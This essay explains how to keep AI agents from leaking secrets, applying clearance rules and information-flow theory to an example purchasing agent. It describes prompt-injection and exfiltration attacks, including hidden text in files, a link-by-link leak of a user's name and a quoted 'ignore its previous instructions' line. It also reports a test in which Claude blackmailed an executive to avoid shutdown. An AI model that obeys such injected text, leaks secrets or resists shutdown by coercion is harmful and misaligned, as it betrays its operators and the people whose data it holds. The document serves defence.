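# Limiting exposure to untrusted parties as a defense for AI agents holding secrets

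## Clearance rules for people and their counterparts for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by reading material and using tools such as email, files or a web browser. Companies and governments now give agents information that outsiders want, and much of what those agents read comes from outsiders. Intelligence services have long had a similar problem with people. An officer who knows secrets also deals with neighbors, foreigners and people met while traveling, any of whom may be trying to learn those secrets. The services therefore set rules about what each officer may know and whom they may deal with. Limiting an agent's exposure to untrusted parties means applying similar rules to software.

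A manufacturer might use an AI agent to buy electric motors for at most $50 each. It gives the agent that limit, a file of past contracts and a mailbox, and the agent asks suppliers for quotes, reads their replies and bargains. A supplier who learned the limit would quote $49.90. The agent can hardly bargain without the limit, or at least something derived from it, but it also has to read mail from the suppliers who must not learn it.

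The maximum price is a secret, meaning information the agent can read but must not pass to unauthorized parties. The suppliers are untrusted parties, meaning they are outside the group whose instructions the agent should follow, which here consists of the purchasing manager and a few colleagues. The term does not imply dishonesty, so it covers a supplier with twenty years' good standing as well as a stranger who wrote a web page on motor prices that the agent opens. Each time text from an untrusted party reaches the agent counts as a contact.

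### How a supplier's text can act as an order

A language model works on one sequence of text, called its context, which contains the operator's instructions, the files and messages opened so far, and the model's own earlier output. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), adds it to the end and predicts again. David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that nothing in this process separates data from instructions. With a database, a programmer can write a query so that whatever a visitor types into a form stays data and never runs as a command, which is why SQL injection, a once-common attack, has become rare. Language models have no equivalent. Developers train models to give more weight to the operator's instructions, and they mark outside text as data, but these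 measures only reduce the risk and don't enforce a separation.

Schneier (2024) pointed out in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* that the old telephone network had the same defect. It carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a whistle of the right pitch could work as a command. AT&T fixed this by redesigning its switches to send commands over a separate channel.

Manipulation means getting an agent to act against its operator's wishes through what it reads or is told. One form is prompt injection, where the attacker places instructions in material that the operator meant the agent to treat only as data. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. A motor supplier could similarly hide white text in a PDF quote, telling the agent to reply with the approved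 price range. The other form is persuasion in conversation. The supplier could claim that the purchasing manager has agreed to share budgets and ask the agent to confirm the figure, or ask whether $44 would be out of the question, then $48, then $52, and note where the answers change.

In practice the two forms overlap. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported to the company in 2025. The email is written as a follow-up to a meeting about a restructuring. It lists some plausible office chores, then tells the reader's AI assistant that it has full authorization to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to an outside system. When a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's mail about new employees, the attack worked in half of the tests. That figure is a per-contact success rate, the probability that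 one hostile contact manipulates the agent. It covers one email, one request and a model that has since had successors, so it doesn't indicate the rate today. Filters struggle with messages like this because they contain no telltale string, and OpenAI compares catching them to detecting a lie.

An attacker who manipulates an agent still has to get the secret out. OpenAI's engineers say an attack needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. A contact is a source. The typical sink is an outbound channel, meaning any way an agent's output can reach an untrusted party. Outgoing mail is one, and so is opening a link, because the web address can carry the secret to whoever runs the site. The purchasing agent's bargaining is also an outbound channel, because every counteroffer gives the supplier a little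 information about the maximum.

### Need-to-know

A security clearance is a finding that a person is fit to see information up to a certain level, but it does not entitle them to see any particular piece of it. American rules also require need-to-know, meaning a present task that calls for the information. Under *Access to Classified Information* (1995), the Federal Register's text of Executive Order 12968, an authorized holder of the information must determine that the prospective recipient requires access to specific classified information for a lawful government function. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) makes agency heads responsible for working out which missions and staff require access.

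The counterpart of need-to-know for an agent is to give it only the data its current task requires. For example, an agent buying motors gets the maximum price for motors and the old motor contracts, but no other prices, and it loses access to both when the order closes. The operator, or software the operator controls, chooses the data. If the agent could fetch whatever it judged useful, a supplier who had manipulated it could influence what it fetched.

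Restricting agents' access conflicts with the reason for using them. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) observes that organizations deploy AI because it can process far more material than people can, so "large-scale access goes with the territory." Martin once headed the British government's protective security agency, and Mercer researches AI agents at the Alan Turing Institute. They also expect agents to develop privilege creep, which happens among employees when nobody cancels their old access rights as they change jobs, so their access grows over the years. An agent might even cause it by telling a manager that it needs more access to finish its work.

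### Compartmentation

Compartmentation divides secrets among separate groups so that one betrayal exposes only one part. The best-known American example is *sensitive compartmented information (SCI)*, which the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines as classified information about intelligence sources, methods or analysis that agencies must handle within formal access control systems. To access this information, a person needs both a clearance and a specific access approval. *ICS 700-1*, a security glossary of the US intelligence agencies, lists physical, electronic and human controls for checking both at the entrance.

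With agents, an operator can run separate instances, each a running copy of the model with its own context. The manufacturer might use one instance per supplier, so that the first supplier cannot coax the second supplier's quote out of its instance. In one respect this separation is easier to maintain than with employees, who remember what they learned in one compartment when they move to another. An instance keeps nothing after it shuts down unless the operator has given it persistent memory, meaning notes that an agent stores in one session and reads in later ones.

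In another respect, compartmentalization is harder with AI agents than with people. Human compartments have different members, and a bribe that tempts one person may not tempt another. Instances of the same model may share a weakness, so that what works on one works on the others. A supplier who finds the right wording can send it to every instance with a mailbox. Separating the instances still limits what each can reveal, but the same message may work on all of them.

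### Contact reporting

Contact reporting is the duty to tell a security office about specified dealings with outsiders. The Director of National Intelligence, acting as Security Executive Agent, set the American rules in Directive 3 (Security Executive Agent, 2017). They apply to government employees, contractors and consultants who have access to classified information or hold a sensitive position. These people must report any unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence entity. They must also report any continuing association with a foreign national that involves affection, obligation or intimacy, and any contact in which they exchange personal information with one, whether in person or online. Limited or casual public contact is exempt.

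Anyone with access to secret material must also report any attempt, by whatever means, to obtain it through elicitation, blackmail, coercion or enticement. An appendix lists what the report must contain: the date, the people involved, the method of contact, any electronic address, the type of information sought and the background. Covered people must report certain behavior in colleagues too, such as unexplained affluence or an unwillingness to follow security rules. Agency heads must analyze the reports and act on them, and someone who fails to report can lose eligibility for access.

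For an agent, the equivalent of a contact report would be a log of untrusted sources. For each page, file or message, software outside the model would record who wrote it, how it arrived, what requests it contained and what the agent did next. The appendix on elicitation could serve as a template with few changes. David C advises developers to log enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs and outputs, because attackers usually have to refine an attack over several attempts, and unsuccessful attempts leave traces such as failed tool calls. The log would also be more complete than any human report, because nobody has to decide whether a contact was casual. But a person or another system would still have to read it to recognize elicitation, such as three questions about price that seem innocent separately but not together.

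The human rule is a limited model for AI agents because nearly all the detail in Directive 3 concerns unofficial contact, such as friendships, romances and holidays. The directive leaves each agency to write its own requirements for official dealings with foreign nationals. All of an AI agent's contacts are official, including every supplier email the purchasing agent reads, so its whole exposure falls in the part the directive leaves to agencies.

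### Contact limits

A contact limit forbids or rations dealings with specified outsiders or sources. American clearance rules contain fewer such limits than one might expect. Directive 3 requires a covered person to report a friendship with a foreigner but does not prohibit it. The clearest limit is on private travel abroad. A covered person must submit an itinerary and, with some exceptions, get approval beforehand, and the agency may refuse if the trip presents an unacceptable risk. According to ODNI's briefing on the directive, *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, agencies may impose stricter travel rules, including outright prohibitions.

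Limits are much easier to impose on agents than on people. The manufacturer can let its purchasing agent receive mail only from six approved suppliers, cap the number of messages each may send, and block the open web while the maximum price is in the agent's context. No employee would accept such limits. They also make the agent less useful, since it will miss a better motor offered by a supplier outside the approved six.

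David C reports a stricter rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's own. A supplier is not allowed to see the purchasing agent's maximum price, so an instance that opens a supplier's email could not have it either, and a single agent could no longer do the job. The company would have to split the work between an instance that reads the mail and another that knows the price, and then control what passes between them. That requires an information-flow rule, which limits where data with a given label may go and is enforced by software outside the model. It also requires declassification, an approved exception that lets information derived from a secret leave its protected area, because a counteroffer of $43 derives from the $50 maximum and still has to reach the supplier.

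### AI on classified networks

The comparison with cleared staff now applies to real deployments. In May 2026, the War Department's release *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to deploy AI on the US military's Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7 networks. Impact Level 6 is for information classified up to the secret level, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). The release also reported that GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, had attracted more than 1.3 million users in five months and had hundreds of thousands of agents. By July the platform had almost 1.7 million users, according to Kelley (2026) in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. In October, Lawrence (2026) reported in *Pentagon launches pilot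 program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that the Pentagon would try out AI in the classification process itself.

These numbers measure adoption, and it is harder to infer exposure from them. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quoted an unnamed official who could neither build agents on GenAI.mil nor connect it to an inbox. This seems inconsistent with the hundreds of thousands of agents in the May release, though the official may have had a more capable kind of agent in mind, or permissions may differ between offices. Whether or not it is intended, the lack of an inbox strictly limits an assistant's contact with other parties. The same official described how much the restrictions slow work, saying that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home did the work of four hours on government systems. This is one person's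 estimate, but it suggests that the pressure to loosen such limits will be strong.

A closed network does not keep hostile text out either. Intelligence files contain a lot of text that adversaries wrote, such as intercepted messages and captured documents, so an agent that summarizes these files is exposed to those adversaries.

### Proposals to treat AI systems as insiders

Three recent works argue that security offices should treat AI systems much like trusted staff. They agree more on the problem than on the solution, and none recommends limiting contact with outsiders.

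Martin and Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and note that "entity" could replace "person." They divide personnel security into measures taken before an organization trusts someone, measures taken afterwards, and foundations such as governance and culture. Before a model is deployed, they suggest, evaluations could stand in for vetting, and a model card, the developer's description of the model, could serve as a sort of CV. A public body might keep records of a model's past wrongdoing. After deployment, the measures include monitoring and tools that detect data leaving the organization. They recommend joint work between personnel security and AI professionals, better tests of a model's ability to resist subversion, and extreme caution before anyone deploys fully autonomous systems. They also want models from different vendors to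 check one another's outputs, which ought to help against shared weaknesses. They have reservations about restricting access, which they call only "seemingly simple" because access controls are never watertight and a determined insider can usually find a way round them.

They also acknowledge that personnel security relies on established processes and customs, "many of which have only a limited basis in empirical evidence," and they call the evidence on insider risk flimsy for humans and AI alike. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, their first, shorter statement of the case, contained much the same admission in January 2025. The admission deserves some weight because it comes from a former head of a national security agency. The long use of need-to-know and contact reporting shows that institutions find them worth keeping, but not how many secrets they have protected.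 Anyone who applies them to software will lack that evidence too.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, June 2026), a policy memorandum from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, starts from the legal definitions, under which an insider has authorized access and takes actions that can damage national security, wittingly or not. Models on classified networks have authorized access, and experiments in which models lied, sabotaged work or tried to copy themselves suggest that they could take such actions. Yet most insider-risk rules refer to "a person" or "personnel," so the programs that monitor employees may not cover AI models. The memorandum recommends adversarial testing in the setting where the model will work, continuous monitoring that can block an action, and control measures that still work if a model evades both the testing and the monitoring.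 It also recommends that agencies define in advance which behaviors would lead them to revoke a model's access.

The memorandum calls the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose, but its evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. It concedes that misbehavior in contrived tests need not recur in deployment. The legal definition may fit both cases, but the causes and remedies differ. Graves (2026) is more careful in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, arguing that models do not betray anyone for money, ideology or ego, but that a model with access and discretion occupies "an insider-like position."

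Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, a military college, focuses on the CIA, whose deputy director said in April 2026 that AI co-workers would help analysts draft key judgments within a couple of years. Graves proposes an AI counterintelligence officer, employed by the agency rather than the vendor. This officer would track which datasets each agent accessed and which reports it helped shape, and would recheck each model periodically, as agencies reinvestigate cleared staff. If an agent proved unreliable, the officer would work out which past judgments to reopen. Graves cites Robert Hanssen and Aldrich Ames, who spied for Moscow from inside the FBI and the CIA, as warnings because routine monitoring caught neither. Graves sees one advantage of models over human officers, which is that an agency can pause them, copy them, test them at scale and partly inspect their internal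 activity.

OpenAI comes closest to recommending human-style limits, advising companies to ask what controls a human would have in the agent's position and implement them. Its example is a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects that some customers will lie and some will succeed, so software caps what the worker can pay out. The cap limits the loss from a successful manipulation but doesn't restrict the worker's contact with customers.

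### Manipulated agents and agents that misbehave unprompted

Martin and Mercer include "external influence" among the characteristics on which insiders differ. Insiders range from people who act on their own initiative to those whom an outside power manipulates, directs or coerces. The same range exists for AI, and most of the evidence in the two American proposals concerns models acting on their own initiative. Graves opens with an experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Claude control of a fictional company's email account. Claude found emails showing that an executive named Kyle planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle called off the shutdown. Anthropic ran similar scenarios on 16 models from several developers, and most showed some propensity to blackmail, though by May 2026 the company reported a rate near zero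 for one of its newer models. A ban on external mail would not have prevented Claude's threat, because no outsider took part and everything Claude used came from inside the company.

A supplier's hidden instruction might get the purchasing agent to reveal its maximum price. The agent might also volunteer the figure to an honest supplier because its goal is to close orders quickly, or it might attach the wrong file by accident, which security officers call a spill. Contact limits and a log of untrusted sources reduce only the danger from hidden instructions. Need-to-know and compartmentation protect against all three kinds of leak, because an agent cannot reveal what it does not have. Checks on outbound channels also apply whatever the cause of the leak.

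The two kinds of failure are not always clearly distinct. Martin and Mercer mention systems that change their behavior after exposure to new data, and others that drift because well-meaning developers keep adjusting their prompts. An ordinary email from a supplier could set off a failure that the supplier never intended. But among human insiders, they consider those directed by a capable outside power, such as a hostile state, to have the greatest potential for harm. If the same is true of agents, limiting contact targets the worst cases, though it doesn't make an agent that misbehaves unprompted any less dangerous.

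## What information-flow theory can guarantee

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer, so it needed clearance rules that a machine could enforce. MITRE, a research corporation, wrote them as mathematics. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) defined a compromise as a process accessing information without the right clearance or need-to-know. Bell and LaPadula also insisted that a model of a secure system give absolute, not probabilistic, answers.

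That standard makes the theory attractive for AI agents. A low per-contact success rate reflects only the attacks tried so far, and the next attacker may do better. A guarantee about what software outside the model will let through does not depend on the attacker's skill, though it does depend on several other conditions.

### Bell and LaPadula: no read up, no write down

The Bell-LaPadula model divides a computer into subjects, which are running programs, and objects, such as files and messages. Each has a security level made up of a rank, such as secret or top secret, and a set of need-to-know categories. One level dominates another if its rank is at least as high and it includes all of the other's categories. McLean restated the model's rules in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, a 1985 Naval Research Laboratory note. A subject may read an object only if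 the subject's clearance dominates the object's classification ("no read up"). A subject may add to an object only if the object's classification dominates the subject's current level ("no write down," which Bell and LaPadula called the \*-property, or "star property"). A table of individual permissions must also allow the access.

The purchasing agent needs only two levels. The file with the $50 maximum is high, and mail to and from suppliers is low. An instance running at the high level may read both the file and suppliers' mail, since reading down is allowed, but it may not send mail to a supplier, because that would be writing down. An instance running at the low level may correspond with suppliers but can't open the file.

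No-read-up is the ordinary clearance rule. No-write-down has no close counterpart for people, because a service trusts a cleared officer not to copy secrets into unclassified documents. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974), a later volume of the same project, explains why programs need it. A program that can read a high file and write to a low one might copy information down. The low file's label would then no longer match its contents, and the system could not track where its secrets are. So the system must forbid that combination of accesses in advance.

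The argument uses an assumption from *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) that, unless we know what a program does, we should treat everything it reads as flowing into everything it writes. This is often too pessimistic for conventional software, since a programmer can inspect the code and see, for example, that a payroll figure never reaches the log file. But it is nearly literally true of a language model, because any token in the context can influence any later output, and nobody can yet determine which ones did.

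Bell and LaPadula proved that a system that starts in a secure state and makes only secure changes will stay secure. Others cited this Basic Security Theorem as a reason to build military computers on their model. In his note, McLean reversed the model's *-property, so that programs could copy secrets into unclassified files, and proved the same theorem for the reversed rule. The theorem holds for almost any definition of "secure," so a vendor's proof that an agent framework enforces its policy does not show that the policy is a good one.

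### Denning: labels that combine

Two labels, high and low, are too few for a company that must also keep each supplier's quote from the others. Denning's work from the 1970s, which Sandhu's tutorial reviews, gives a more general form of policy. An information-flow policy consists of a set of labels, a relation that specifies which labels may flow to which, and a join, which gives the label for combined information. The join of two labels must be the lowest label that both may flow to. With a few further conditions, such as a bottom label for public information, the labels form a mathematical structure called a lattice.

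The simplest useful lattice uses sets of categories as labels. Suppose the manufacturer has one category for the maximum price and one for each of its six suppliers. Public material is labeled with the empty set. An instance that has opened supplier A's quote has the label {A}, and it may write to supplier A, who is entitled to see {A}. If it then opens supplier B's quote, its label becomes {A, B}, and it may write to neither supplier. If it also opens the price file, its label becomes {A, B, maximum}, which no outsider may receive. Seven categories allow 2⁷ = 128 labels, but a real organization needs only a few of them. Sandhu describes a military lattice that used 21 of 1,024 possible labels.

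In this scheme labels only grow, so an agent that keeps reading for a week will end up allowed to write to almost nobody. The remedy is to end the session and start another with an empty context.

### Biba and the Chinese Wall

Nothing so far protects the agent from what it reads. Bell and LaPadula's rules let a high instance open any supplier's email, even one with hidden instructions, because the email is not secret. In the mid-1970s Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, addressed this problem by reversing the model and using its levels to measure integrity, meaning how far the system may rely on something. Under his low-water-mark policy, the version most relevant to agents, a subject may read anything, but its integrity falls to that of the least reliable thing it has read. It may write only to objects at or below its own integrity level.

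A purchasing instance would start with high integrity, because its only input would be the manager's instructions. At that level it could place orders and change the list of approved suppliers. Once it opened a supplier's email, it would drop to low integrity and lose both powers. This is almost the same as the rule that David C reported from Willison and Bista, under which a model's privileges fall to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing.

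If the manufacturer applies both models, an instance that has read the price file and a supplier's email cannot write to suppliers or place orders. It can still write the purchasing manager a memo marked confidential and unreliable.

David Brewer and Michael Nash published the Chinese Wall policy in 1989 for financial firms whose analysts advise competing companies. The policy groups competitors into conflict-of-interest classes. An analyst may open a company's file unless they have already opened another company's file in the same class. For example, a new analyst may open the file of either of two rival banks, but not both. A second rule restricts writing, so that two analysts can't pass one bank's information to its rival through a third company's file.

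With the six motor suppliers in one conflict class, an instance that has opened A's quote can't open B's. The operator could also put the maximum price and all supplier mail in the same class, so that an instance that has read either can't receive the other. This limits contact based on what the instance has already read. But an instance that can open only one supplier's quote can't compare quotes, which is half of the agent's job, so the company would need another instance that reads all the quotes and writes to no supplier.

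### Noninterference

The models above regulate reading and writing, and they depend on somebody having identified every way to do either. In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a definition based on what an outsider can observe. High activity does not interfere with a low observer if the observer would see exactly the same thing had that activity never happened.

For a secret value, the test is to run the system twice and change only the secret. Let *m* be the maximum price, *e* the sequence of emails a supplier sends, and view(*m*, *e*) everything the supplier sees in return. The price does not interfere with the supplier if

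view(*m*, *e*) = view(*m′*, *e*) for every *m*, *m′* and *e*.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the two sides must have the same probability distribution rather than the same wording. The condition covers every possible *e*, so if it holds, no supplier can learn anything about the price from the agent, whatever emails they send.

A purchasing agent that bargains sensibly fails this test, because the point of telling it a maximum price is to make its decisions depend on that price. With a maximum of $50, it turns down an offer of $60, but with a maximum of $80, it might accept.

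### Why persuasion doesn't defeat an outside check

Suppose every action the agent takes must pass through a gateway, an ordinary program that the operator controls. When the agent requests the price file, the gateway marks the agent's context as secret before handing over the contents. It then blocks all messages from that context to anyone outside the company, without reading them.

Suppose a supplier's email succeeds completely, so the model will write anything the supplier wants. The model's output is still only a request to the gateway, which allows or blocks it based only on the mark and the recipient. The model can't remove the mark, because the gateway keeps it outside the context and takes no instructions from text. The model can choose the recipient, but the gateway blocks any recipient outside the company. A more persuasive email can change which request reaches the gateway, but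 the price would stay inside the company even if the per-contact success rate were 100 percent.

The block has to cover indirect routes too. A manipulated instance could write "$50" into a shared notes file, and an unmarked instance could read the notes and mail them out. To prevent this, the gateway gives the notes the same mark as the context that wrote them and marks any context that later opens them. Persistent memory needs marks for the same reason.

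Defenses that rely on the model's own judgment lack this property. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studied agents whose instructions required a strict consent check whenever somebody requested private information. The attacker invited the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, which the model did not classify as a request, so the check never started. The paper argues that when a model enforces privacy by interpreting a conversation that the adversary helps to write, the defense is itself the attack surface.

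*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares using a model to deny unauthorized access to a probabilistic version of the NX bit, a hardware flag that stops a processor from running data as code. Engineers can build on the flag because it works every time. If a model correctly denies unauthorized access 99 percent of the time, attackers will search for the other 1 percent, and they can try endless variations of text.

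### What the guarantee assumes

The gateway can only act on labels, so the labels have to be right. If the purchasing manager mentions the $50 limit in an ordinary email to a colleague and the agent opens that email, the limit arrives unlabeled. Shim and colleagues take labels from a record's origin and owner rather than asking the agent to infer what is sensitive, which at least keeps the attacker from influencing them. Mailboxes are especially hard to label. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two*, a commentary on Meta's design rule, asks how to separate spam, which is untrusted, from private mail, which is sensitive, when both arrive in the same inbox. Many messages are both, such as a supplier's quote, which is untrusted text but also confidential from the other suppliers.

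Labels must also stay correct. McLean (1987) illustrated this with System Z, an imaginary computer that responds to any access request by downgrading everything to the lowest security level and granting the request. Every state it passes through still satisfies Bell and LaPadula's definition of security. Defenders of their model replied that it implicitly forbids changing the level of an object in use, a condition known as tranquility. McLean answered that the published model contains no such condition and that one of its own rules violates it, because a system that never relabeled anything would be too restrictive. In an AI agent, the language model should therefore not be able to change labels. If the purchasing agent could reclassify the price file, a supplier could gain access by persuading it to do so.

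Another assumption is complete mediation, meaning every action goes through the check. Christodorescu and colleagues consider this hard to arrange for agents because the boundary between deciding and acting is blurred. A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks can't distinguish sending a bid from closing a window. One research design therefore checks the web requests the clicks produce, where the difference is visible.

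Someone also has to write the policy, which is harder for an agent than for a phone app. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but an agent's task can change with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user asking an agent to comment on item 745 in a software project's task list. The agent should get write access to that item's comment box and nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the item, the permissions should change, but by then the agent's context contains text from strangers, so it can't safely choose its new permissions. Clearing the context solves this but also discards what the agent had learned.

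### Declassification

A company that blocked every message from an instance that knows the maximum price would keep the price secret but could not buy any motors. Bell recognized this problem in 1974. The *-property treated every program as untrustworthy, although some might never mix information of different levels, so Bell exempted a set of trusted subjects. A subject qualified only if someone demonstrated that it would not cause the kind of compromise the rule prevents. Nobody can demonstrate that for a language model that reads suppliers' mail.

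Sandhu describes the usual arrangement, in which information may pass from high to low only through a sanitizing process. A lattice requires that any flow permitted in two steps also be permitted directly. This arrangement breaks that rule, so designers treat it as an exception outside the theory. The proof then covers everything except the sanitizer, which handles the messages that could carry secrets from high to low.

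A person can check a sanitizer that is a simple program with a fixed set of outputs, but one that has to judge free text will probably be another model. Shim and colleagues use a model for this step, but they isolate it from the conversation and only let it compare the protected records with the proposed output. An attacker can't send it messages directly but can still influence the output it examines.

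Comparing text with records also misses disclosures that contain no secret text. In one attack, the outsider creates a shared page that mixes true and false statements about a patient and asks the agent to clean it up. The outsider can then tell which statements are true by seeing which ones the agent keeps. A gateway that checks only labels would stop this attack by blocking any edit to a shared page from a context that had read the patient's file. A sanitizer that searches the edit for medical information could let the edit through, because the agent wrote none.

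### Finding the maximum price with yes-or-no questions

Even a perfect sanitizer leaks if the outsider can use it repeatedly. Suppose the manufacturer lets through only "yes" or "no" answers to whether a price is acceptable. A supplier knows from experience that any buyer's limit for this kind of motor is a whole number of dollars from $30 to $149, which leaves 120 possibilities. The true limit is $50, and the agent answers honestly. The supplier uses bisection, asking each time about a price near the middle of the remaining range.

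| Price the supplier asks about | Reply | Limits still possible |
|---|---|---|
| $90 | no | $30 to $89 (60 values) |
| $60 | no | $30 to $59 (30) |
| $45 | yes | $45 to $59 (15) |
| $52 | no | $45 to $51 (7) |
| $48 | yes | $48 to $51 (4) |
| $50 | yes | $50 or $51 (2) |
| $51 | no | $50 (1) |

Seven questions are enough whatever the limit is. A series of *k* yes-or-no replies has at most 2ᵏ possible outcomes, so the supplier needs ⌈log₂ *N*⌉ questions to identify one of *N* values, which is the smallest *k* for which 2ᵏ is at least *N*. Six replies distinguish only 64 values, and seven distinguish 128. Working in cents would not help the buyer much, because the supplier would need only 14 questions to identify one of the 12,000 possible limits from $30.00 to $149.99.

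Nobody manipulated the agent. Each reply was true, authorized and harmless by itself. A filter searching the outgoing mail for the number 50 would have found nothing, because only the supplier wrote that number.

One defense is to cap the number of questions each supplier can ask. By the same arithmetic, if the gateway allows three, a supplier can only narrow the limit to 15 possible values, provided it can't open a second account or share answers with a competitor. Restricting contact can therefore reduce leakage even when the supplier isn't trying to persuade the agent.

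It works better to make the agent's "yes" binding, so that accepting a price closes the sale. The supplier in the table would then sell at $45 on its third question and never reach $50. To be sure of selling at exactly the limit, it would have to start at $149 and come down a dollar at a time, which takes 100 questions. Alternatively, the purchasing manager could fix a series of offers in advance, say $38, $41 and $43, and have the gateway send them in order whatever the supplier writes. The supplier's emails then can't reveal more than it could infer from those three offers, because the agent no longer uses the maximum when it replies.

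### Confinement and covert channels

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and fears that it will pass the data to the program's owner. An operator whose agent has been manipulated is in the same position, with the attacker in place of the program's owner.

Lampson listed ways a program could leak data to its owner. The program could remember the data until its owner next called it, write it to a file the owner can read, or send the owner a message. It could encode the data in its bill, which the owner has to see. If the computer prevents two programs from using a file at the same time, the program could open and close a file in a pattern, which the owner could detect by trying to open the same file. It could also vary its load on the machine while another of the owner's programs measured the slowdown.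 Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel and the slowdown a covert channel, meaning one not intended for communication.

An agent can leak a secret through a channel that carries only a few bits at a time, such as its choice of which link to follow. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (the tag is Willison's name for a dangerous mix of agent abilities) describes a July 2026 attack on Claude's web tool. Anthropic had prevented the model from visiting web addresses that it composed itself, to stop it from putting secrets in them. But it could follow links on pages it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and a notice telling AI assistants to find their user's profile by navigating letter by letter. Every link was permitted, and the order of the visits spelled out the user's name. Anthropic has since closed that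 route. With 26 links to choose from, each visit conveys up to log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits (a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely). Two visits would be enough to identify the manufacturer's limit among 120 values.

Timing can leak information just as well. Suppose the gateway lets the purchasing agent send suppliers only a fixed sentence acknowledging receipt. A manipulated instance that can choose which minute of the hour to send it can convey any of 60 values with one acknowledgment and any of 3,600 with two.

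Under Lampson's rules, a confined program must keep nothing from one call to the next, and it must call no other program unless that program is trusted or also confined. For the bill and for covert channels, Lampson proposed masking, in which the customer rather than the program determines what goes into them. Lampson admitted that this sounds absurd for a bill but pointed out that industrial purchasing already works this way. The buyer issues a purchase order with the price on it, and the vendor can accept or refuse. With masking, the gateway in the timing example would send all acknowledgments itself, on the hour.

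According to Purdue University lecture notes on a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, a system can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but closing covert channels carries an unreasonable performance penalty. Lampson's less demanding alternative to masking every channel was to accept some leakage and limit its rate. How well this protects a secret depends on the secret's size. At one bit an hour, a thousand-page archive would take many years to leak, while the maximum price would take seven hours. Shim and colleagues exclude side channels such as traffic analysis from their guarantee.

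### Corrupted decisions that leak nothing

A supplier can profit from the agent without learning the maximum price. Hidden text in its quote might lead the agent to tell the purchasing manager that the other motors fail in damp conditions. The manager then pays $49 for a motor when a good one was available at $41. No confidential information leaves the company, and every confidentiality rule in this section holds.

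In 1973, Lampson distinguished between a program that leaks the customer's data and one that fails to perform as advertised. He saw no general technical solution to the second problem short of certifying the program. Bad work at least leaves evidence in the output, while a leak usually leaves no sign. OpenAI acknowledges a similar limit in Lockdown Mode, a 2026 ChatGPT setting that restricts outgoing network requests. In the help page that Willison quotes, the company warns that injected text can still affect the accuracy of a response.

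Biba's rules address this problem by preventing an instance that has read a supplier's text from placing the order. But that instance's recommendation is useless unless a person or program eventually reads it. Letting them act on low-integrity advice is an exception to the integrity rules, just as declassification is an exception to the secrecy rules, and it is equally hard to check.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

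Few people who assemble an agent from off-the-shelf tools will define a lattice first. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives them a rule that is easier to remember, which is never to combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can steal data from an agent that has all three. Willison also distrusts products that claim to catch 95 percent of attacks, because that is a failing grade in web security. The advice is roughly the *-property with two levels, but it is less strict. Bell and LaPadula would never let a program that has read a secret write to a low recipient, while Willison would allow it if no outsider's text can reach the program.

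Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and on a similarly named rule for programmers of the Chromium browser. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have at most two of these properties within one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

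An agent that needs all three must not work autonomously, and needs at least a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta also allows a session to change configuration partway through. For example, an agent might first browse the open web under [A] and [C], then make a one-way switch to reading internal systems with outgoing communication disabled.

Willison's trifecta covers only theft, a limit Willison (2025) acknowledged in *New prompt injection papers* when welcoming Meta's version. Meta adds sensitive systems to [B] and changes of state to [C], so its version also covers an agent that a stranger tricks into deleting files or making payments. Meta also permits the combination under supervision, whereas Willison tells users to avoid it.

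The purchasing agent has all three properties. Without [A], it could hear only from trusted senders, which excludes suppliers. Without [B], it would not know the maximum price when bargaining, and without [C], it could draft replies but not send them. Under Meta's rule, it would probably keep all three and have the purchasing manager approve each message. The manager then becomes the sanitizer, but may approve "No, $52 is too much" on Thursday without remembering the three earlier replies.

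Willison soon pointed out in a forum thread (simonw, 2025) that Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state as "safe." An agent with both can do damage even without access to private data. A purchasing agent that has never seen the maximum price could still send abusive mail in the company's name or, if it can place orders, buy 10,000 unneeded motors.

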